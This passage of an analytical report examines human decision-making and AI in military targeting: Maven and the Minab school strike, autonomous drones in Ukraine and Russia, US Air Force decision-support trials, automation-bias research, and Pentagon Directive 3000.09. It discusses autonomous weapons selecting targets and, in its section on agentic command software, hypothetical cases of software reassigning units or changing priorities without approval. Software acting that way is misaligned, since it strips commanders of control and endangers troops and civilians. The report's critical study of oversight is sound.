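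Both sides describe the same arrangement, and the defence is right that Maven has no authority to decide. It cannot refuse a target, and nobody can hold it responsible. But a commander's power to decide is of little use if the commander cannot tell good nominations from bad ones. The person who approved the Minab target presumably saw it described as a Revolutionary Guard facility and recommended for the first day, with nothing to suggest a problem. Approving it would have been reasonable on that information, and formally it would have been a human decision.

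The Minab case is weaker evidence about ranking and filtering than it first appears. The false classification was in the database before Maven used it, and a planner with a paper list would have read the same entry. There is no public evidence that the software hid the 2019 note from anyone or ranked the school higher than a human staff would have. The case does show that the software changed what people thought they still had to check.

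### What would settle the question

The published totals don't show how carefully anyone considered a target, because that depends partly on how many people shared the work and when they did it. Everything CENTCOM has released is consistent with ten officers approving the first day's 1,000 targets over five ten-hour days, which would have given them half an hour per target. It is also consistent with a single officer approving them all in one ten-hour day, at 36 seconds per target.

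The number of refusals would help, but a low number is hard to interpret. Officers who approve 99 per cent of nominations may be rubber-stamping them, or the staff may be sending up good ones. Inspectors could distinguish the two by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the approvers caught. For example, they could label a clinic as a barracks and make recent photographs of it available for approvers to check. Giving the same list to a staff without the software would show whether Maven made approvers more or less careful.

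Another test could isolate the effect of ranking by giving two groups of officers the same candidate targets in different random orders and comparing what they approve. If a target's position on the list affects whether officers approve it, the ranking is partly determining the decision, regardless of who holds the authority; if it doesn't, the officers are judging for themselves. A military that already runs regular exercises with Maven has everything it needs to run this test cheaply.

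Investigators probably have most of the answers about the Minab school strike. They could establish who approved the school as a target, how long that person had to decide, whether the screen showed the date of the imagery, and whether anyone asked about it. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. By September officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, although they had made no final decision on timing. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. The House and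 Senate defence bills both contained language to force the report's release, but negotiators had not yet agreed on a final text.

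## Drones that choose the target in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software has begun to take over tactical decisions from attack drone crews. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and in most of them a person still picks the target. But in a few reported cases, people chose only an area or a building, and software on the drone chose what to hit there. Nearly all the evidence for these cases comes from Ukrainians, and its quality varies a lot.

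### Who decides in an ordinary drone strike

A typical strike uses a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. CSIS estimates that hitting one target with one such drone takes three to six people. The team includes a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

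The commander therefore holds engagement authority, and the pilot carries out the attack. Unlike the F-16 pilot bombing coordinates through cloud, the drone pilot can watch the target almost until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian comes into view.

But that knowledge depends on a radio link, which the crew also needs to steer the drone. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

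### What each added function takes from the crew

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry on drones, distinguishes three functions that people often group together as "AI". tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports his view that two are already in use and the third, target selection, is in early combat testing on both sides.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
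|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Steers the drone into an object that the operator has marked | Which object to attack |
| Target recognition | Labels objects in the camera picture, such as vehicles | Whether the label is right, and whether to attack |
| Target selection | Picks an object that fits a stored profile and attacks it | Where to send the drone, and which profiles to load |

Terminal guidance changes the operator's role the least, because the operator still chooses the target. The Hornet, an American-made drone that many Ukrainian units fly, locks on to its designated target at about 300 to 400 metres and keeps going even if jamming cuts the link, according to The Counteroffensive's *How Ukraine is cutting off Russia’s land corridor to Crimea*. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover that distance in 11 to 14 seconds, and if the link fails, nobody can call off the attack in that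 time.

Target recognition software helps an operator find objects in a poor image. The operator can still reject a label but, as with Maven, an operator in a hurry may look only at the objects the software has marked. Ukraine's defence ministry offers partners a dataset for training such software, with millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet.

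A drone that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon system, because nobody approves the particular object it attacks. The people who send it decide on a place and a description, and whatever fits the description there becomes the target.

### Why jamming makes the decision earlier and broader

An operator can choose a target only while receiving video from the drone. If jamming covers the last kilometre of the route, the crew must choose before the drone enters that stretch, and if it covers the whole route, they must choose before launch.

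The earlier a drone's crew chooses a target, the less specific it can be about anything that moves. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves about 130 metres in the 12 seconds or so after a lock-on, and the camera can follow it. During a 15-minute flight without a link, the truck could move 10 kilometres, which would make an order to hit that particular truck useless. The crew therefore has to load a broader order, such as to hit any military truck on a certain stretch of road, and so approves a whole class of objects without having seen the one that the drone will hit.

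A drone can fly a stored route to a building without selecting a target, because the building does not move. However, jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, and a drone that navigates by camera may not arrive precisely enough to hit a fuel tank. Software that recognises the tank can correct the last part of the flight, which is presumably why a force would add target selection even against a fixed site.

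Wood and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which an operator controls the drone until the link fails and the software then finishes the mission. A commander who launches such a drone delegates the decision to the software only if the link fails, which depends on enemy jamming. The commander has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link should continue to the marked target, give up or look for another target. These options give the software very different powers, although the same drone could have all of them.

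Crews can also respond to jamming by improving the link. Ukraine's Azov unit was the first to fit Starlink satellite terminals to Hornets, an official at the manufacturer told The Counteroffensive, and the drones now reach 200 kilometres. Even at that distance, a crew with a working link can wait until late in the flight to decide whether to strike a particular object. Another reason to want autonomy is the number of people each strike requires. CSIS stresses that three to six is a lot, and that software is the only way to reduce the number.

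### The test near Bakhmut

The only source for the earliest reported case is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and the first public report to 10 June 2026.

Kokhanovskyy said the Ukrainians launched ten quadcopters in what they called Terminator mode, according to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. The drones flew to a set area and searched it for targets. They had no link to anyone on the ground and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

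Nobody has published footage of the attack. The Ukrainians inferred the result from what they found afterwards, on a front where artillery or another unit's drones could have hit the same soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) nonetheless treats the deaths as established. The deaths are plausible, since the technology existed and Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he makes drones for a living, so he has an interest in people believing that they work.

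If the account is right, the last human decision was to launch the drones at that area. This was a tactical decision, though in his published remarks Kokhanovskyy doesn't identify who authorised it or their rank. Whoever did so knew where the drones would search, and presumably believed that only Russian troops were there, but could not know which soldiers the drones would find or whether one of them was wounded or trying to surrender, and so protected by the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons designed to target people, according to Outlook India, and such a ban would clearly cover these drones.

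The missing link also limited what the Ukrainians could learn from the test. When a crew loses a piloted drone, it still has the video up to that point. Here the only evidence was bodies and a truck, and the Ukrainians could not check how the software had classified them or what the other drones had hit.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. The evidence of how Russia built it is much better than the evidence of what it has attacked. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart in June 2025 and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that students and robotics firms can buy for a few hundred dollars. Russia had been using the V2U in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

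The V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the ground. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. American Tomahawk missiles already matched images of the terrain in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out. The more important claim is that the V2U can select its own targets.

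A teardown can show that a drone has the hardware to choose a target. To establish that a V2U chose a particular target, investigators would need its software and some record of the flight, and nobody has published those for any V2U strike. CSIS writes that no one has fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement fits the public evidence better. Beskrestnov believes that Russia has been using the V2U to train its neural network, which suggests that the drone is still experimental.

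With a V2U in autonomous mode, the last human decision would be a tactical-level crew's decision to launch it. The crew would know the area and perhaps the kinds of object the software looks for. It is unclear whether the crew chooses those kinds or developers set them beforehand. If developers set them, the crew depends on somebody else's criteria, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait did.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

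In 2026 Ukrainians began to find similar equipment in the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov examined a Molniya that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and compared it to the V2U. He warned people that a drone detector would no longer protect them, presumably because detectors pick up radio signals. Ukrainian forces first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, near the southern city of Zaporizhzhia, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

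On 6 July about six of these drones flew at a petrol station in the city. One failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The New York Times investigated the attack and published its findings in August. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and that its software had then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. The data on the computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see the stored terrain images and read the code, which they said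 showed what the software had been trained to attack.

Code that lists propane tanks is much better evidence that the software could select them as targets than a missing antenna is. A missing antenna proves only that nobody was steering the drone, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, since a drone could also follow a programmed route to a fixed point.

The evidence about this particular drone is weaker. The reporters saw two other Molniyas that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The accounts of the code come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Russia has not confirmed them. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote CSIS's analysis, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone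 with such a system killing civilians, if the findings are correct. They probably are for this version of the Molniya, and one drone in the group is unlikely to have worked differently from the rest.

The last human decision, to send the drone to that petrol station, was tactical, but someone more senior may have decided that petrol stations in general were worth attacking. A week later the Russian military analyst Alexei Leonkov told the state-owned outlet Ukraina.ru (*"Следом прилетает ракета"*, 2026) that Russian drones were burning out petrol stations in a zone 100 kilometres deep to deprive Ukrainian forces of fuel. Leonkov is a commentator and does not speak for anyone in command. If he is right about the aim, though, the crews were carrying out a decision about the course of a campaign.

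Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that a legal system which looks for individual intent will struggle to hold anyone responsible. The operators did not choose these three people, but by the investigators' account they chose a particular petrol station in a city, and they must have known that people might be near it. Exploding propane tanks would have endangered those people even if the software had worked perfectly. A court would not need to know how the drone's software chose between tanks to ask whether anyone should have approved the station as a target.

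The drone flew into a wall before reaching the tanks, so a bad choice of target did not cause the deaths either. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building, or seen the people below and turned away. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether software picks worse targets than people do, and more about the danger of having nobody who can steer or abort.

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that workers have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but it could also lead the software to pick another object that resembles one.

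### What Delta coordinates

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its units track them with battlefield management software called Delta. Volunteers created Delta in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It now combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who send sightings through a chatbot.

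According to CSIS, this kind of software is used to build a shared picture of the battle, assign tasks, show whose drone is where and keep drones out of one another's way. Delta also helps units tell friend from foe and streams live video with AI analysis. So a commander planning a strike can see that another unit's drone is already over the target, or that the people in a trench are Ukrainian.

Delta has no authority to engage targets. The local commander still decides whether to engage, with better information about neighbouring units, though a wrong symbol on the map could mislead that commander. Delta's developers built it around what front-line units asked for, and CSIS contrasts this with systems that let a senior commander micromanage the whole force. CSIS expects software at this level to eventually make decisions itself, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon, which would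 take over much of the decision-making that Delta now leaves to the unit.

Delta cannot show where a drone without a radio link is after launch, and nobody can send it an update if Ukrainian soldiers move into its search area. A commander would have to reserve the area beforehand and keep everyone else out until the drone had run out of power, so limits on area and time matter far more than they do for a piloted drone.

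### The rule and the practice

The Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rules are internal instructions to units and developers that no published policy or law supports. CSIS's earlier report *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that the government had refused to regulate military AI so that developers could respond quickly to needs at the front.

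Much of the known practice follows the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of Ukraine's 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock on to targets, track them and guide themselves over the last metres, but that none of them select and attack targets without an operator. The ministry says that an operator of its new interceptor drones selects the incoming drone and orders the engagement, and the software carries out most of the remaining steps. Channel 24 reports that the Bakhmut test has not been repeated because of the rules.

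But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had been testing a system that selects its own targets, using it against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. No one has reported any deaths from these tests. The tests probably had high-level approval, so the ministry apparently allows exceptions to its own rule, at least for tests against objects. Units may also be operating close to what the rule forbids. Yelyzaveta Demchenko, a Ukrainian intelligence analyst, told The Counteroffensive that a "target library" lets drones pick a military truck out of a civilian convoy and engage it autonomously. Her description could mean that the software selects the truck, or only that it follows one an operator has approved, and the rule permits only the latter.

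Some critics think the rule achieves little even when units obey it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the software. His concern is reasonable for an operator who approves one suggested target after another, but it applies much less to a pilot who finds a vehicle on the video and marks it.

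The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) declares that the requirement for a human to approve each engagement is "effectively dead" because of this war. It proposes that commanders take responsibility for choosing the drone's program and marking on a map where it may operate. The claim is premature for Ukraine as a whole, since full autonomy remains rare there and most systems still have an operator who approves or supervises the attack, according to The Cipher Brief. But it fits the Bakhmut test, in which people decided only the program and the area before the ten drones left.

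## US Air Force experiments in dividing command decisions between crews and software

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, which compared the same people working with and without software. This comparison helps show how much the software contributes to a decision and how much its users do, which is hard to tell in a real war. The software was far faster than the crews, and in the third trial the best program also produced usable plans more often. The Air Force has published much less about whether crews noticed when the software was wrong.

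### Three decisions of an air battle manager

An air battle manager does the tactical work of directing aircraft during a battle and working out which should deal with which target. The Air Force has split the job into separate "decision functions", and each of the three sprints in 2025 covered one. Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, built a tool for that function in about two weeks, and crews tried it in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

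| Sprint | Decision | Who took part | Main published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What action to take against something on the battlefield | US and Canadian crews, five software teams | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use on a target | US crews, seven software teams | Answers in under ten seconds; accuracy similar to people's |
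| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to carry out the whole attack or other action | US, Canadian and British crews, seven software teams | Under one minute against 19; 97 per cent of the best tool's plans usable against 48 per cent of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force crews, seven software teams | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account |

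Most of these figures come from press releases by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing. They are initial results, reported without margins of error or the number of trials.

The first sprint has the clearest published design, which Henley (2025) describes in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Crews fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, and assessors compared the two. With the software, crews took about a seventh of the time per decision. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had managed alone, with about the same error rate.

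Some of that gain may come from practice, since the crews used the software only in their second battle, but practice alone is very unlikely to have made them seven times faster. A more serious concern is that the tools may have suited these crews and this scenario unusually well, because the programmers adjusted them on the crews' advice during the sprint.

The decision in DASH 1 also combined different kinds of judgement. The software had to determine which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying something, were possible, permissible and desirable. Checking whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether the rules of engagement permit an attack can require judging what the commander who issued them intended. Henley gives a single comparison of errors for the whole function, so a tool that miscalculated fuel and one that misapplied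 the rules could have had the same score.

### Six thousand answers in an hour

DASH 2 focused on matching a weapon system to an already identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

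That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution from one tool would need almost 17 hours. In practice the officer has to rely on the software's ranking, as with Maven. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds to generate ten options, while the crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. Those times would make the software 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who heads the team, said it was 16 times faster. The two officers may have been comparing different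 things, such as the software's running time and the time a crew needed to use its options.

Claude also said that some of the options were not viable. For example, the software could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud over the target. He blamed the short sprint, which left no time to "build in the checks and balances". Henley reports one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. That is encouraging for the programmers, but a crew could easily miss a mistake like the infrared one, because the weapon suits the target and fails only in that day's weather.

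### Plans that work 97 per cent of the time

In DASH 3 the software had to produce complete courses of action. For example, a bomber might approach a target along several routes, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, surveillance or attacks on air defences. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that crews took around 19 minutes to produce their options, only 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time.

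This compares the best software with ordinary crews. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a sceptic who came to trust the tools during the sprint, called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the programmers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but he remained wary of language models that had not learned military jargon.

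Trained officers in the crews produced usable plans 48 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the software, so they might also struggle to recognise an unusable plan from a computer. But finding a flaw in someone else's plan may be easier than avoiding one in your own, especially with 18 extra minutes to look. DASH 3 could have tested this, but the published results cover only the quality of the crews' and the software's separate plans, not of the plans that crews chose after seeing the software's suggestions.

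A commander would want that third figure most. Crews might have raised the best tool's 97 per cent to 99 by rejecting bad plans, or lowered it to 90 by replacing good plans with worse ones of their own. The drop is a realistic possibility, because research has found that a person and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked weapons for each action, and the third added the support each pairing would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that in each simulation, a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory linked tools from three different software teams.

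When one tool's output feeds into the next, errors can carry through to the final plan. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them between stages, the whole plan will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Crews could improve on this by checking each stage, but that would use up some of the time the tools had saved. In July Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

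Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that one task had taken his crew 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. The crew could instead have spent the whole hour on one task and used the spare 50 minutes to look for errors. A commander should decide how to divide the saved time between checking and further attacks, and that decision will probably affect the number of mistakes more than a small improvement in the software would.

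MASH also connected tactical work to higher-level decisions. An air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or a cyberattack. Ohlund said that the manager's job in such cases is to "package the options for the general", and that he wants computers to do this. The general would then choose from a list that three programs had assembled and a captain might have checked for ten minutes.

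### Easy conditions

The crews knew that a bad plan in these simulations would not kill anyone. The published results do not cover trials in which an enemy fed the software false signals, or in which a database contained an old entry like the one for the school in Minab. An enemy who knew how a tool ranked targets could use decoys to fill the top of the list, and the software would still respond in eight seconds.

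The Air Force seems to be making the problems harder. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a sprint reported in September 2026 in which the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working, but gives no performance figures for it. Changing the rules is a useful test because software that keeps applying the old ones would recommend attacks the commander had just forbidden. Ohlund said the sprints were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

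These gaps matter more because the software developed in the sprints could be used in combat. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who works on the project, said the Air Force built the whole framework to move validated tools to the classified networks that crews would use in a war.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Researchers also study the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice. The War Zone reported that in an earlier US test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

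Horowitz and Kahn measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in a survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified a military target by themselves. Most then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with a description of how much testing or training the adviser had, while a control group received none. Participants could then change their answer. Abandoning a correct answer after bad advice from the algorithm indicated automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite its good advice indicated aversion.

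People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew more confident in the software without making them better at judging it.

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey, and found that the cadets were less prone to misjudge the advice. They had thought cadets might defer to machines because they expect to fight at high speed, or might be more careful because the academy teaches them about AI and they expect to use it in combat.

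This is good news, but training may not be the reason. The public took the survey by mid-2023, and the cadets took it about two years later, when people had lived with chatbots for longer. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did might have been more conscientious than the rest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

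Cadets answering a survey are in a very different position from a crew in its tenth hour on duty. The Patriot crews of 2003 had plenty of military training, in which they had learned to trust the system.

Crews may also check software less carefully as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a crew uses a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time and catches two-thirds of its mistakes. Out of 100 plans, ten bad ones get through. With a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time, the crew stops checking and all three bad plans get through. The more accurate tool is still the better choice, even with a careless crew. But if an enemy then finds a way to spoil half of its plans, 50 bad ones get through because the crew no longer checks them.

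### What officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers instead measure how willing they are to use AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for higher command (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The survey concerned strategic-level decisions and used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an imaginary system to estimate how much each one affects people's answers.

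Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left some control to a human and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko takes these findings as evidence against earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that service members questioned the merits of teaming with AI for tactical uses in a hypothetical war against an enemy about as strong as the United States. Their trust again depended on the machine's technical features, its effectiveness and oversight of its use. The experiment varied nine attributes, according to the Modern War Institute's version of the paper.

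Lushenko thinks officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, and cites a survey of senior British officers with largely consistent results. That may be true of their attitudes, but an officer who tells a researcher that human control matters may still approve whatever is at the top of the list when there are forty more targets to get through. Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and grew more trusting within days. It would be useful to know whether she also checked the software's output less.

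### Two reassignments that look alike

The tools in the published sprints recommended actions to people. Agentic software can also take actions, such as searching databases, passing tasks to other programs or sending orders. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the system.

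Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine whether existing tests could justify confidence in such software. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for the assumptions behind those practices.

Software that assigns military units can pass its tests and still make a dangerous change, because testers commonly assume that they can sort a system's possible behaviour into classes and try one example from each. This works for a calculator, since one that adds 2 and 3 correctly will probably add 4 and 5 correctly too. Richard and colleagues imagine software that assigns units across a theatre and proposes two changes. The first moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second moves the unit screening the main attack (guarding the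 attacking force against surprise) one hour before the attack begins. A tester would class both as unit reassignments. If the tester tries only the first and it works, the software passes, and the main attack may later go ahead without protection.

Giving screening units their own class would help, but moving the same unit might be harmless a day later, when the attack is over. A unit's importance depends on the commander's changing plan, which a tester writing a list months earlier can't know. There are also far too many possible combinations of units, places and times to list.

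The test leaves open which units the software may reassign without approval. If its tools let it reassign any unit, it can remove the screen even if no commander decided to give it that power. A human staff officer would probably know to ask first, but the software will stop only if someone has defined which reassignments need approval and built that limit into its tools.

In a related example, software changes priorities across several levels of command. It might do so in response to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The new priorities could be identical in both cases. Subordinate headquarters would start moving their units to match, and an error could spread before anyone noticed.

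Software that keeps track of the battle from one shift to the next may pass on its own inferences along with what sensors detected, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The software's behaviour can also change as its memory fills up, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has installed a new version.

Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and a dozen interviews, and used hypothetical examples. They didn't test any software and largely left human supervision out of their assessment of methods. Classified programmes may already have solutions. Their argument about reassignments still holds, because it depends only on how testers choose their samples. They conclude that a force can't currently justify a broad claim that such a system is safe to use, but might justify narrower claims about stated missions, with limits the software enforces and a known amount of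 variation between runs.

### Which decisions a commander could hand over

The case for letting software draft tactical options is strong. It can list the weapons that would work against a target and calculate routes, fuel and timing much faster than a crew, and in the sprints it made about as many mistakes as people or fewer. An experienced officer can check much of its output against known facts, such as an aircraft's range or the weather report. The crew should still choose among the options, and the commander should decide how much time the crew must spend on each one.

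The sprints provide much less support for letting software determine what the rules permit. DASH 1 included that judgement, but its published results don't report it separately. The sprints provide no support for giving software engagement authority, since a person made the final decision in every sprint with published results.

The evidence is even thinner at the operational level. DASH tested the work of tactical crews, Lushenko asked about attitudes, and Richard and colleagues reasoned from imagined cases. A bad weapon match can kill the wrong people but usually spoils only one attack, while a bad reassignment of units can expose a whole force, and the commander may not learn of it until the enemy arrives. A headquarters could reasonably let software move maintenance units between support areas if the software could not also move the units protecting an attack. Testers don't yet have a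 way to tell a good change of plan from a misunderstanding, which they would need before a headquarters let software set priorities for a campaign.

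## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

American commanders cannot decide on their own to let a new weapon choose its targets. Since 2012 a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, has determined which officials must approve such a weapon before it goes into service. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who or what selects the target. It bans none of them, but requires extra approval for some of those that select their own targets.

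The directive is much clearer about who may put an autonomous weapon into service than about who must judge a particular attack. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but no revised version had become public by early December.

### What commanders and operators must be able to do

The directive's main standard obliges the armed services to ensure that a weapon's design allows "commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, directs its use or operates it to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

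The directive covers all three roles in one sentence and does not divide the duties among them. In practice, people in each role make different decisions and so have different duties. For example, an officer who authorises a group of drones to search a stretch of road needs to know who else uses the road and what the software will attack. The officer directing the mission chooses when to launch, and should call it off if a refugee convoy sets out. The operator switches the search function on and, if there is a radio link, switches it off when something goes wrong.

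The directive's most specific provisions are for helping the operator. The controls must show the weapon's current status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. The tactical director who readied the Patriot launchers in Iraq in 2003, apparently without realising that they would fire at once, needed this information.

Other duties fall on people far from the weapon:

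| Who | Decision or duty |
|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon officials | Whether certain autonomous weapons may enter development, and later service |
| Military services | Designing and testing the weapon, reviewing its legality, certifying that operators have had training |
| Combatant commanders | Using the weapon within the terms of its approval |
| Operators | Running it with appropriate care |

Combatant commanders are the four-star officers who run American operations in a region, such as the head of CENTCOM, or a worldwide task such as special operations. They must get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it. A commander might therefore have full authority to bomb enemy trucks but still need permission from Washington to load software that lets a drone select the trucks itself.

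### Three categories of weapon

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target and whether an operator can step in afterwards.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop the engagement | Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode |
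| Autonomous, without that supervision | The weapon | The ten drones reported near Bakhmut |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. FAS's *weapons autonomy* quotes the directive's 2012 edition, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 edition drops "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

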